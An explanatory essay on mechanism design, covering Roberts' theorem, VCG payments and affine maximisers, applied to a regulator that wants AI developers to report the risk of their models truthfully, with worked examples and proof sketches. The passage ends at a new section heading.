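# Roberts' theorem and truthful risk disclosure by AI developers to a regulator that counts harm to third parties

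## What a regulator asks AI developers, and why they may not tell the truth

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a goal and works out rules to achieve it. A planner wants to base a decision on facts that only the participants know. The participants have their own stake in the decision, so the planner looks for rules under which reporting the facts truthfully is in their interest. Economists have used the theory to design auctions, votes on public works and pollution taxes. It also applies to a government that wants AI companies to report how dangerous their models are and will use the reports to decide which models the companies may release.

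Two results bear most directly on that government's problem. Roberts' theorem, from 1979, describes the decision rules compatible with honest reporting when payments depend only on what the participants report. A 2013 paper by Cai, Mahdian, Mehta and Waggoner, about markets for daily-deal coupons, describes which goals that count a third party's welfare are compatible with honest reporting when payments may also depend on what happens afterwards.

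### What the developer knows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of information that a developer holds and a government usually lacks, including details of current and planned training runs, the results of internal safety tests, near misses, and evidence that a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The paper also lists reasons for a company to withhold some of this information. A frank report can reveal commercial secrets to competitors, hurt the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and no company wants to be the only frank one. Kolt and colleagues count deliberate misreporting among the obstacles to any reporting scheme. They add that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

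Those reasons apply even when the report has no consequences for the company. The company has a bigger reason to misreport when the report decides what it may sell, and American lawmakers are considering rules of that kind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft, first reported by Reuters, that would let the federal government stop a release. Anthropic, a leading developer, has proposed its own bill. Under that bill, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Applying such a rule requires an estimate of that risk, and the developer is best placed to make it.

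Existing disclosure laws for the most advanced models do little to close the gap between what developers know and what regulators know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what California and New York require companies to disclose about models they use internally. Both states ask for summaries of the risk assessments but not the underlying test data, so regulators have to accept the company's description without being able to check it.

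### Two models that look alike from outside

The sums in this example are invented and given in millions of dollars. A developer has finished a model, and the regulator can allow full release, restricted release (to a vetted group of customers, say) or no release. Full release is worth 400 to the developer, restricted release is worth 150, and no release is worth nothing. A disaster would cost the public 50,000, which is fifty times the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft. The developer bears none of that loss. It is *third-party harm*, meaning that it falls on people who make no report and pay nothing in the scheme.

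The model is either safer or riskier, and only the developer knows which. The safer model has a 0.4% chance of causing the disaster under full release and a 0.04% chance under restricted release. For the riskier model, the chances are 1% and 0.1%. The regulator scores each outcome by subtracting the expected harm from the outcome's value to the developer. For example, full release of the safer model scores 400 minus 0.4% of 50,000, which is 200.

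| | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer, either model | 400 | 150 | 0 |
| Expected harm, safer model | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Regulator's score, safer model | **200** | 130 | 0 |
| Expected harm, riskier model | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Regulator's score, riskier model | −100 | **100** | 0 |

So the regulator wants full release for the safer model and restricted release for the riskier one. If it asks the developer which kind of model it has and acts on the answer, the developer of a riskier model gets 150 by telling the truth and 400 by claiming to have the safer kind. Lying gains the company 250, but it also raises the public's expected loss from 50 to 500, so the regulator's score falls from 100 to −100.

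A regulator who expects this will stop believing the answers, which also leads to worse outcomes. Suppose half of all models are of each kind. Without usable reports, the regulator has to treat them all alike. Full release for every model scores 50 on average and restricted release scores 115, so the regulator restricts them all. Full release would score higher only if more than about 74% of models were of the safer kind. With honest reports, the average would have been 150. The loss of 35 comes entirely from the safer models, which get only restricted release because their developers can't show that they are safer. Honest developers can therefore gain from a scheme that makes lying unattractive. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines success as keeping providers that break the requirements out of the market while keeping those that meet them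 in.

### The vocabulary

An *outcome* is what the regulator decides, here one of the three release options. A developer's *valuation* is how much each outcome is worth to it in money. A developer's *type* is everything relevant that it knows and the regulator does not, namely its valuation and its estimate of the risk. A *report* is a statement of a type, which may be false. A *decision rule* *f* maps the developers' types to an outcome. The regulator in the example would like to apply the rule that returns full release for the safer type and restricted release for the riskier one, but it can apply that rule only to reports.

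The regulator's other instrument is a *payment*, such as a licence fee, a tax or a subsidy. A *report-only payment* depends only on the reports and the decision, not on what happens afterwards. A decision rule and a set of payments together form a *mechanism*.

Preferences are *quasi-linear* when a payment is subtracted from the value of the outcome. A developer that values full release at 400 and pays 90 for it is left with 310, and it would accept restricted release instead only if that also left it with at least 310. The assumption puts everyone's gains and losses on a single scale. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* point out that this makes them comparable across participants.

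A mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is at least as good for each developer as any other report, whatever the others report. In symbols, write *t*ᵢ for developer *i*'s true type, *t*′ᵢ for any other type it might claim, *t*₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, *v*ᵢ for the valuation that belongs to the true type and *p*ᵢ for the payment. The mechanism is truthful if, in every case,

*v*ᵢ(*f*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ)) − *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*f*(*t*′ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ)) − *p*ᵢ(*t*′ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ).

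The left side is what the developer keeps after an honest report, and the right side is what it keeps after a false one. This is a demanding standard because honesty must be the developer's best choice whatever the others report, so that it doesn't need to guess whether they are honest. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) contrasts this standard with an earlier pollution licence scheme by Kwerel, under which a firm does best to be honest as long as it expects the other firms to be honest too.

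A decision rule is *implementable* if payments exist that make honest reporting optimal. Very few rules make honest reporting optimal without payments. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, applies when there are no payments, at least three outcomes are possible, and participants may rank them in any order. The only truthful rules that can reach every outcome are then dictatorships, in which one participant always gets its favourite. With a single AI developer and three release options, such a rule would let the developer decide for itself.

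Payments, or a substitute for them, attach a disadvantage to a claim that firms would otherwise want to make. The background material for the 2007 Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel gives an example from environmental policy. Firms that claim that cutting emissions would cost them a lot must accept a low level of activity, because otherwise every firm will make the same claim.

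### Why it is enough to ask directly

A real regulator is unlikely to ask a company to write down its type. It might instead hold interviews, run several rounds of questions, let developers apply for licences in stages, or auction permissions to release. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to search through all such procedures for one that works. If any procedure implements a decision rule, then so does a truthful mechanism in which developers report only their types.

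The proof starts with any procedure in which each type of developer has a course of action that is best for it whatever the others do. An office can replace this procedure by asking each developer for its type, carrying out that type's best course of action on the developer's behalf under the old procedure, and applying the resulting outcome and payment. If a developer lied, the office would act for it as though it were some other type. The developer could have acted that way itself under the old procedure, and by assumption it would have gained nothing. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, and the outcomes and payments are the same as before.

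The principle is most useful for proving that something is impossible. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, on the same 2007 award, describes a woman who may sell her piano to a man, where neither knows what it is worth to the other. No truthful direct mechanism with voluntary participation produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the piano more than the seller does, so no form of haggling, bidding or arbitration can do it either. In the same way, a proof that no truthful direct mechanism gives full release to the safer model and restricted release to the riskier one would also rule out every more elaborate questionnaire that relied on the same kind of payments.

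Nisan points out that procedures with several rounds can need far less communication than a direct mechanism, so the revelation principle is no guide to how a regulator should collect information in practice. The direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone), but it may also have dishonest ones. Whitmeyer (2026) calls the principle "a principle of optimism" in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, which proves that a designer who wants to rely on it in every possible setting has to assume that the participants will play the equilibrium she likes best.

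The standard of truthfulness used here reduces that worry, since honesty stays optimal even when others lie, though a lie may sometimes do equally well. Whitmeyer also offers a solution when the designer can set payments without limit, each participant's value depends only on its own information, and the types are statistically independent. The designer adds side bets between participants. Each bet is worth zero on average as long as the others are honest, so the bets change neither honest behaviour nor average payments. If participants misreport systematically, the bets stop being fair, and with large enough stakes the honest equilibrium is the only one left. The designer can then come as close as she likes to her original result.

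### The menu

If the other developers' reports are held fixed, a truthful mechanism with report-only payments amounts, for any one developer, to a *menu* that sets a price for each outcome the developer could bring about. The developer receives the outcome it likes best at those prices. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea to work by Hammond in 1979 and gives its usual name in economics, the taxation principle.

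Nisan's proof first shows that a truthful mechanism works like a menu. If two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, a developer whose honest report led to the higher price would send the other report instead. So each outcome has one price, and the developer's own report can affect what it pays only by changing the outcome. The developer must also receive its favourite outcome at those prices, because otherwise it would send whatever report produced its favourite. The proof then shows that any mechanism that works like a menu is truthful. An honest report already gets the developer the best item at the listed prices, and a false one can at most get it a different item at the listed price.

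Vickrey's second-price auction is the simplest case. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder in effect faces a menu with two options, which are to buy the object at the highest bid among the others or to get nothing and pay nothing. A bidder's own bid determines which option it gets but does not affect either price. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, everyone has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them.

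With only one AI developer, there are no other reports to hold fixed, and the menu is a price list that the regulator sets in advance. Suppose the regulator charges 230 for full release, 30 for restricted release and nothing for no release. The developer in the example would keep 170 from full release and 120 from restricted release, so it chooses full release. If full release were priced at 300, the developer would keep only 100 from it and would choose restricted release instead. The choice depends on the prices and the developer's own valuation, so two developers who value the outcomes alike will make the same choice from the same menu even if their models differ in risk, unless the prices leave them indifferent between options.

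### Prices equal to the harm done to others

The best-known way to set the prices is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The regulator picks the outcome with the highest total value to all participants, then charges each one for the loss its presence causes the others. This charge is the best total the others could have had without it, minus the total they actually get. If full release of a model would take business worth 60 from a rival and restricted release would take none, the developer pays 60 for full release and nothing for restricted release. The developer's value from the outcome, minus its payment, then equals the total value for everyone minus an amount that its own report cannot change. It therefore does best when the total is highest, and an honest report lets the regulator find that outcome. Similar payments work for rules called affine maximisers, which use weighted totals.

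The method extends to harm outside the group of participants, provided that the regulator knows how large the harm is. For a public project with a known cost, Nisan adds the government as an extra participant whose valuation everybody already knows. Dasgupta and colleagues took a similar approach to pollution. They expected firms that did not know how the regulator would set taxes to tend to exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution. In their scheme, each firm reports what it would cost to cut its emissions, and the regulator works out the emission levels that minimise environmental damage plus the firms' total costs. Each firm then pays a tax equal to the damage plus the other firms' costs, adjusted by an amount that the firm cannot influence. This tax makes honesty best for each firm, whatever the other firms report.

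Their regulator, however, knew how much damage any level of emissions would do and could measure the emissions at no cost. The firms' only private information was their own costs. With the two AI models, the private information is about the public's losses. The regulator could know for certain that full release is worth 400 to the developer and still have no idea whether the public would lose 200 or 500.

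## Compare the regulator's objective with Roberts' theorem

Maximising the developers' total value minus the expected harm is only one possible aim for a regulator. It might instead want to protect whichever firm fares worst under the decision, to give small firms more say than large ones, or to avoid imposing a big loss on one company for modest gains to another. Each aim leads to a different decision rule, and Roberts' theorem, by the economist Kevin Roberts, identifies which rules can be implemented with report-only payments. Of these three alternatives, only the rule that gives small firms more say can be.

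### The theorem

Mishra and Sen (2018) set out the theorem's conditions in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*. There are finitely many outcomes but at least three, and the rule chooses each of them for some combination of reports. A developer's type is its valuation, which can assign any real number to each outcome. Preferences are quasi-linear. The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always lead to the same outcome.

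Under these conditions, every implementable rule has the same form. Each developer *i* has a weight *k*ᵢ, which is zero or positive, and at least one developer's weight is positive. Each outcome *a* has a constant *C*(*a*), which may be any number. Whatever the developers report, the rule chooses an outcome with the highest value of

*k*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *k*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *k*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*) + *C*(*a*).

A rule of this form is an affine maximiser. The regulator has to set the weights and constants in advance because they stay the same for all reports. Multiplying every weight and constant by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, and neither does adding the same number to every constant.

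The family includes the rule used in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which results from equal weights and equal constants. If one developer has all the weight, it picks its favourite outcome at prices that the regulator has fixed. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) calls this a fixed-price dictatorship. Without payments, dictatorship would be the only possibility, but here it is one extreme of a much larger family.

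With only one developer, the formula reduces to a price list. If the developer's weight is 1, each outcome's price is the negative of its constant.

The constants let the regulator favour some outcomes over others before it sees any reports. Mishra and Sen also study rules that treat all outcomes alike, for which the constants drop out of the formula. Their example is a city planner with no preference of its own between an opera house, a school and a park. An AI regulator has its own views about full release and no release, so it will want the constants. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, suggest that the constants can represent externalities or the welfare of future generations. An AI regulator could use them for an estimate of public harm that doesn't depend on the reports.

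A very low constant doesn't ban an outcome, because valuations have no upper limit and a high enough report would overcome any constant. A regulator that wants to exclude an outcome has to remove it from the list of possible outcomes, which Nisan's definition of an affine maximiser allows. The theorem then applies to the remaining outcomes if there are at least three.

### A rule that fails

Suppose the regulator wants to protect the developer that does worst. For each outcome, it takes the lowest value that any developer reports, and it chooses the outcome where this value is highest. Developer A reports values of 1, 5 and 0 for outcomes *x*, *y* and *z*. If developer B reports 1, 0 and 0, the lowest values are 1, 0 and 0, and the regulator chooses *x*. If B reports 12, 10 and 10 instead, the lowest values are 1, 5 and 0, and the regulator chooses *y*.

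No payments can make B honest in both cases. B faces the same menu of payments both times, because A's report hasn't changed. When B's true values are 1, 0 and 0, it prefers *x* to *y* by 1, so it will accept *x* only if *x* costs at most 1 more than *y*. But when its true values are 12, 10 and 10, it prefers *x* to *y* by 2, so it will accept *y* only if *x* costs at least 2 more.

The rule fails because it depends on how well off B is overall. In the second case B values every outcome more highly, so the regulator stops worrying about B and gives A what it wants. But B's choice from a menu can only reveal how much more B would pay for one outcome than for another. A firm that would be well off under any decision can therefore always claim to be badly off, and no price will prevent it from doing so.

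### Payments that make an affine maximiser truthful

For an affine maximiser, suitable payments always exist, as long as the regulator settles ties without looking at the reports. To find developer *i*'s payment, leave its own value out of the score and write

*S*ᵢ(*a*) = the sum of *k*ⱼ*v*ⱼ(*a*) over all the other developers *j*, plus *C*(*a*).

Let *b* be the outcome for which *S*ᵢ is highest. This is the outcome that the rule would choose if developer *i* had no weight. When the rule actually chooses *a*, developer *i* pays

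*p*ᵢ = [*S*ᵢ(*b*) − *S*ᵢ(*a*)] / *k*ᵢ.

A developer whose weight is zero pays nothing. These are the payments that Ma and colleagues use, restated for quasi-linear preferences.

The proof of truthfulness extends the argument for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to weights and constants. If the rule chooses *a*, a developer with a positive weight keeps *v*ᵢ(*a*) − *p*ᵢ, which equals

[*k*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*a*) + *S*ᵢ(*a*)] / *k*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ(*b*) / *k*ᵢ.

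The first bracket is the full score of outcome *a*, calculated from the developer's true valuation and the others' reports. The developer's own report can't change the last term. If the developer reports honestly, the rule chooses the outcome that maximizes this score, so the developer can't gain by lying. A developer with zero weight can't change the outcome or its own payment, so it can't gain by lying either.

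These payments are never negative, so the regulator doesn't have to subsidise anyone. Developer *i* never pays for outcome *b*, so if it reports honestly, it does at least as well as it would with its least favourite outcome and no payment.

### An example with two developers

Suppose A and B have competing models. Under outcome *x*, A's model gets full release and B's gets none. Under *y*, both get restricted release. Under *z*, B's gets full release and A's gets none. The regulator wants to support B, the smaller firm, so it gives B a weight of 2 and A a weight of 1. It also has a reservation about *x*, so it gives *x* a constant of −2. The values are invented and in millions of dollars.

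| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A (weight 1) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to B (weight 2) | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Constant | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 8 | **14** | 12 |
| Price to A | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| What A would keep | −4 | **2** | 0 |
| Price to B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| What B would keep | 0 | **3** | 2 |

Outcome *y* has the highest score. Without A, the scores for *x*, *y* and *z* would be −2, 10 and 12, so the rule would choose *z*. A's presence lowers the rest of the score from 12 to 10, so A pays 2. Without B, the scores would be 8, 4 and 0, so the rule would choose *x*. B's presence lowers the rest of the score from 8 to 4. Because each of B's dollars counts twice, B pays half of that difference, or 2.

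Both developers prefer *y* at the prices they face. To get *x*, A would have to claim that *x* was worth more than 16, and would then pay 14 for something worth 10. To get *z*, B would have to claim that *z* was worth more than 7, and would then keep 2 instead of 3.

An unweighted total without constants would have been 10, 9 and 6, so *x* would have won. Either the extra weight for B or the reservation about *x* alone is enough to change the decision to *y*. The constants also affect what firms pay when the decision stays the same. If the regulator dropped its reservation about *x* but kept the weights, *y* would still win, and B would pay 3 instead of 2.

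Nisan proves that the rule determines the payments almost completely. If the possible valuations form a connected set, as they do when any real numbers are possible, two payment schemes that make the same rule truthful can differ only by amounts that don't depend on a developer's own report. The regulator could give A a grant of 5 or charge it an entry fee of 5, but A's price for *x* must stay 12 above its price for *y*. Once the regulator has chosen the weights and constants, it can't raise the fee for one outcome alone to bring in revenue, because that would give some developers a reason to lie.

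### Why no other rule works

Proving that every implementable rule is an affine maximiser is harder. The proof can assume nothing about the payments except that some set of them makes the rule truthful, and it must derive a formula for the rule. The argument below follows a simplified version of Roberts' proof that Ma and colleagues and Carbajal and colleagues both adapt. It is easiest to follow in terms of *leads*, where a developer's lead for *x* over *y* is its value for *x* minus its value for *y*.

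Begin with a single developer and hold the others' reports fixed. Suppose that the rule chooses *x* when this developer has valuation *v* and *y* when it has valuation *v*′. Since it faces the same menu both times, truthfulness requires

*v*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) − *p*(*y*) and *v*′(*y*) − *p*(*y*) ≥ *v*′(*x*) − *p*(*x*).

Adding these inequalities cancels the prices and leaves *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*) ≥ *v*′(*x*) − *v*′(*y*). So the outcome can move from *x* to *y* only if the amount by which the developer values *x* above *y* has not grown. The rule that protects the worst-off firm fails this test, because that amount grew from 1 to 2 for B as the outcome moved from *x* to *y*.

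This leads to a condition on all the developers together, which Roberts called *positive association of differences*. If the rule chooses *x*, and every developer's value for *x* then rises by more than its value for any other outcome, the rule must still choose *x*. (A smaller fall counts as a larger rise.) We can prove this by changing the valuations one developer at a time. If the outcome first moved away from *x* when a particular developer's valuation changed, that developer's value for *x* minus its value for the new outcome must have shrunk or stayed the same. This contradicts the assumption that its value for *x* rose by more than its value for any other outcome.

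The rule's choice between two outcomes doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the rule chooses *x* for one set of valuations, and every developer's lead for *x* over *y* is larger in a second set. Then the rule can't choose *y* for the second set, however the developers value any other outcome *z*. The proof assumes that it does choose *y* and constructs a third set of valuations, in which every developer's lead for *x* over *y* is halfway between its leads in the first two sets and all other outcomes have very low values. Compared with the first set, *x* has gained on every other outcome, so the rule must choose *x*. But *y* has gained on every other outcome compared with the second set, so the rule must also choose *y*, which is a contradiction. This step needs unrestricted valuations because *z* must be allowed to have as low a value as the proof requires.

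With two developers, we can draw the result on a plane. The horizontal axis shows A's lead for *x* over *y*, and the vertical axis shows B's. The rule can choose *x* in one region of the plane and *y* in another. Every point belongs to at least one of these regions, because the rule has to choose *x* or *y* if all the other outcomes are unattractive enough. Only points on the border can belong to both. Moving up and to the right from a point in the *x* region always leads to another point in it, so the border never slopes upwards. If there were only two outcomes, the argument would end here and the border could be curved.

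When there is a third outcome, the border must be straight. Suppose a regulator is reluctant to impose a large loss on one firm, so it accepts a move towards A's preferred outcome only if A's gain is greater than the square of B's loss. Suppose also that A values *x*, *y* and *z* at 3, 1.5 and 0, and B values them at 0, 1 and 2. If the regulator chooses *x* over *y*, A gains 1.5 and B loses 1, so *x* beats *y*. The gain and loss are the same for *y* over *z*, so *y* beats *z*. But if it chooses *x* over *z*, A gains 3 and B loses 2. The square of 2 is 4, so *z* beats *x*, and every outcome is beaten by another.

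A developer's lead for *x* over *z* is its lead for *x* over *y* plus its lead for *y* over *z*. So if one pair of leads puts *x* ahead of *y* and another pair puts *y* ahead of *z*, their sum must put *x* ahead of *z*. The rest of the proof derives the restrictions this places on the borders.

The constants come from cases in which all the developers have the same lead. For any two outcomes, there is a smallest common lead at which the first starts to win. In the example with weights 1 and 2, *x* starts 2 points behind *y*, and each unit of common lead adds 3 points, so the smallest common lead for *x* over *y* is 2/3. It is 0 for *y* over *z*, and 2/3 for *x* over *z*. These numbers add up in the same way as leads do, so we can assign each outcome a number such that the smallest common leads are the differences between the assigned numbers. With a suitable scale and sign, the assigned numbers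 are the constants *C*(*a*).

We shift each border by the smallest common lead, so that it passes through the point where both leads are zero. The addition property then implies that the winning regions for all pairs of outcomes are the same, apart from points on the border. We call this shared region *Q*. Swapping two outcomes negates every lead, so *Q* and its mirror image through the zero point together fill the plane.

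The sum of any two points in *Q* is also in *Q*. So is half of any point in *Q*. If the half were not in *Q*, its negative would be in *Q* or on the border, and doubling that negative would put the negative of the original point there too, which is impossible. The midpoint between any two points in *Q* is therefore in *Q*, so *Q* has no dents. Its mirror image has none either, so the border between them is a straight line.

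The weights are the coefficients in the equation of that line. If the equation is *k*₁ × (A's lead) + *k*₂ × (B's lead) = 0, then *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how the rule trades one developer's gains against the other's losses. They can't have opposite signs, because the border never slopes upwards. Shifting the borders back restores the constants and gives Roberts' formula. The same argument works for more developers, with a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space instead of a line.

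### Simpler proofs

Roberts' own proof is difficult. In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2009) call it "somewhat 'magical'" and replace it with what they describe as a modular proof. They hoped their proof would help extend the theorem to problems with restricted valuations, such as scheduling and auctions of combinations of items.

The argument sketched above comes from *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, 2009). The first proof keeps the central idea of the original and simplifies the technical construction. The second takes a different route and also assumes that at least one developer is decisive. Nikolenko (2008) explains in the lecture notes *Теорема Робертса* that a decisive developer can bring about any outcome, whatever the others report, by claiming a high enough value for it. The first proof implies that such a developer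 always exists when there are three or more outcomes, but Nikolenko mentions no simple direct proof of this.

The second proof uses the decisive developer's menu to find the smallest lead for *x* over *y* with which that developer can still get *x*. This lead equals the difference between the two prices, which depends only on the other developers' leads between *x* and *y* and changes at a constant rate with each of them. In the example, A's price for *x* is 12 higher than its price for *y*. Of this, 10 is twice B's lead for *y* over *x*, and 2 is the regulator's reservation about *x*. If B's lead grew by 1, the difference would grow by 2, which is B's weight divided by A's. The ratio of two firms' weights in Roberts' formula is therefore also the rate at which one firm's reported lead changes the difference between the other's prices.

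Mishra and Sen link the theorem to the older question of how a society should rank alternatives when it knows what each is worth to each person. They start with rules that treat all outcomes alike. Each outcome is then described by a list of values, one for each developer, and they show that an implementable rule ranks all such lists consistently. The ranking is continuous, it puts one list above another if every developer does better under it, and it doesn't change when the same amounts are added to both lists. Any ranking with these properties compares weighted sums. They then use this result to prove the full theorem, including its constants.

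### When some developers have no weight

Roberts also asserted the converse, that every affine maximiser is implementable. Carbajal and colleagues show that this can fail if some weights are zero. They credit Rozenshtrum, who had already found the problem and its solution in a 1999 master's thesis.

Their counterexample has two developers, A and B. The rule chooses A's favourite outcome, and if A has several favourites, it chooses the one B likes least. This is an affine maximiser with a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B, because the outcome always maximises A's value. But suppose A values *x* and *y* at 10 each and *z* at 0, while B values *x* at 6 and *y* at 1. The rule chooses *y* if B reports honestly, but B can get *x*, which it values more, by swapping its reported values for *x* and *y*.

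Payments can't solve this, because *x* would have to cost at least 5 more than *y* for B to accept *y* when it prefers *x* by 5, and at least 5 less than *y* for B to accept *x* when it prefers *y* by 5.

Ties do no harm among developers with positive weights. At the prices given earlier, such a developer's net payoff rises and falls with the score, so it is indifferent between outcomes with equal scores. A developer with zero weight may care a great deal about how the regulator breaks a tie, because the score doesn't include its preferences.

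The counterexample also satisfies positive association of differences. If *x* is one of A's favourites and then gains on every other outcome, it becomes A's only favourite, and the rule chooses it whatever B reports. So the condition, though necessary for truthfulness, is not sufficient. Carbajal and colleagues list it in their introduction as equivalent to truthfulness once the theorem is corrected, but their example contradicts this.

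They repair this by applying the same standard to tie-breaking. First, the developers with positive weights determine which outcomes have the highest score. If several are tied, the rule may use the reports of the zero-weight developers to choose among them, but only in a way that is itself implementable. If that choice ranges over three or more outcomes, it must be another affine maximiser, with new weights and constants that may depend on what the first group reported. The reports of developers that still have no weight may then break any remaining ties, and so on. Each round involves fewer developers, so the process ends. Carbajal and colleagues call such a rule a *lexicographic* affine maximiser because it uses the reports of groups of developers in order, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then second. With unrestricted valuations and at least three possible outcomes, the lexicographic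 affine maximisers are exactly the implementable rules.

In the counterexample, choosing whichever of A's favourites B likes *most* would leave B with no reason to lie and no need to pay anything. Ties of this kind could easily arise in AI regulation, since a developer may not care whether a company in a different line of business gets full or restricted release. A regulator that gives every developer some weight, however small, avoids the problem.

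## Separate known harm from harm only the developer can estimate

The public reports nothing, so its losses can enter Roberts' formula only through the constants. This works if the regulator already knows how large those losses would be. If only the developer knows, payments based only on reports fail, for a reason simpler than Roberts' theorem.

### Harm the regulator already knows

Write *H*(*a*) for the expected third-party harm under outcome *a*, and λ for the weight the regulator gives it. The harm-weighted objective is

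*v*₁(*a*) + *v*₂(*a*) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*) − λ*H*(*a*).

If the regulator fixes *H*(*a*) before anyone reports, this is an affine maximiser in which every developer has a weight of 1 and *C*(*a*) = −λ*H*(*a*). The objective is therefore implementable for any λ.

With a single developer, the price of each outcome is λ times its harm. Suppose the regulator knows it is dealing with the safer model from the running example. When λ is 1, full release costs the developer 200 and restricted release costs 20 (in millions of dollars, as before), so it would keep 200 from full release or 130 from restricted release. These amounts equal the regulator's scores, so the developer picks the outcome the regulator would pick. When λ is 2, the prices double and the developer would keep 0 or 110, so it chooses restricted release. The developer switches from full to restricted release when λ is about 1.4.

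"Known" here means only that the estimate of harm doesn't depend on the developer's report. The estimate can still differ from model to model. If harm rises with something the regulator can observe, such as the computing power used in training, the regulator can publish a separate price list for each level of computing power.

When several developers share responsibility for a known harm, their payments may not cover it. Say two companies want permission to connect their models to the same payment network. Permission is worth 150 to each and would cause 200 in harm to the public. The total value of 300 exceeds the harm, so the regulator agrees. Neither company's 150 would justify the harm alone, so each pays the missing 50, and the regulator collects 100 against a loss of 200. Nisan shows that, for public projects of this kind, a truthful mechanism that always makes the efficient choice cannot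 guarantee to recover the cost without leaving some participants worse off for taking part. The payments lead to the right decision, but a regulator shouldn't count on them to compensate the victims.

### Same valuation, same choice

Now suppose that only the developer knows the risk. Take two types with the same valuation *v*, one with a safer model and one with a riskier model, and hold everyone else's reports fixed. Suppose a truthful mechanism gives the safer type outcome *x* for a payment of *p* and the riskier type outcome *y* for a payment of *q*. The safer type must not gain by claiming to be riskier, and the riskier type must not gain by claiming to be safer:

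*v*(*x*) − *p* ≥ *v*(*y*) − *q* and *v*(*y*) − *q* ≥ *v*(*x*) − *p*.

Both inequalities can hold only if their two sides are equal. So either the two types get the same outcome, or each is indifferent between its own treatment and the other's. Neither inequality includes the harm to the public.

This argument works with two outcomes as well as with three, and under any restriction on valuations that still lets two types have the same valuation. A regulator therefore can't avoid it by reducing the decision to "release or don't", although that would take the decision outside Roberts' theorem. Randomising doesn't help either, because a lottery over outcomes is another item on the menu. The result also covers types whose valuations differ by the same amount for every outcome, since they too make the same choices. Carbajal and colleagues remark that there is little scope for treating such types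 differently.

The only remaining case is a developer who is indifferent between full and restricted release, and it is fragile. If full release costs 250 and restricted release is free, the developer in the example keeps 150 either way. The regulator could then grant full release to whoever reports a safer model, and the mechanism would count as truthful because the developer gains nothing by lying. But if full release were worth 401 to developers instead of 400, they would all claim to have the safer model, and at 399 they would all claim to have the riskier one. The regulator also can't ask for the exact value and set the price to match, because a developer's own report must not change the prices it faces.

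Any small cost of admitting danger, such as a lawsuit, also gives the developer a reason to hide it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe-harbour rules to protect developers that disclose a risk before they have a remedy. Such rules remove that reason, but the developer of a riskier model would still earn more from full release.

A weaker standard of honesty doesn't solve the regulator's problem if the participants' private information is statistically independent. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, require only that honesty be best for a participant who expects the others to be honest. They show that no mechanism can then always choose the outcome with the highest total value if a participant has information that affects the outcome's value to others but not to itself, and that information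 matters to the choice. They explain that one payment per outcome can't get a participant to reveal two separate facts about that outcome, which here are the release's value to the developer and its harm to the public.

### Charging the average harm

A regulator that can't tell the models apart can still charge developers for the average expected harm. If two-thirds of models are of the safer kind, that average is 300 under full release and 30 under restricted release. With those charges, either developer would keep 100 from full release and 120 from restricted release, so both choose restricted release. That is the right choice for the riskier model, but for the safer one, society gets 130 instead of 200.

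The outcome depends on the mix of models:

| Share of safer models | Price of full release | Price of restricted release | Developer keeps (full / restricted) | Both choose | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 35 | 50 / 115 | Restricted | 35 |
| 67% | 300 | 30 | 100 / 120 | Restricted | 47 |
| 80% | 260 | 26 | 140 / 124 | Full | 40 |

The last column compares each result with what the regulator could achieve if it knew every model's risk. In the bottom row, the mistakes are full releases of the riskier models, and each release causes a loss to society of 200.

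The charge is still worth having because it makes developers weigh their business gains against a sensible estimate of harm. When two-thirds of models are safer, a company that values full release at 450 would pay the charge, and society would gain on average.

The simple average is the right charge only if business value is unrelated to risk. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) studies users of a congested facility who cause different amounts of congestion but all pay one price. The best uniform charge is the average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each user responds to the price. The AI regulator's charge should therefore depend on the developers close to switching between full and restricted release. Compared with restricted release, full release adds 180 of expected harm for a safer model and 450 for a riskier one, or 270 on average if two-thirds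 are safer. But if a small price rise would make equal numbers of each kind switch to restricted release, the extra charge for full release should be 315.

### When a disaster would also hurt the developer

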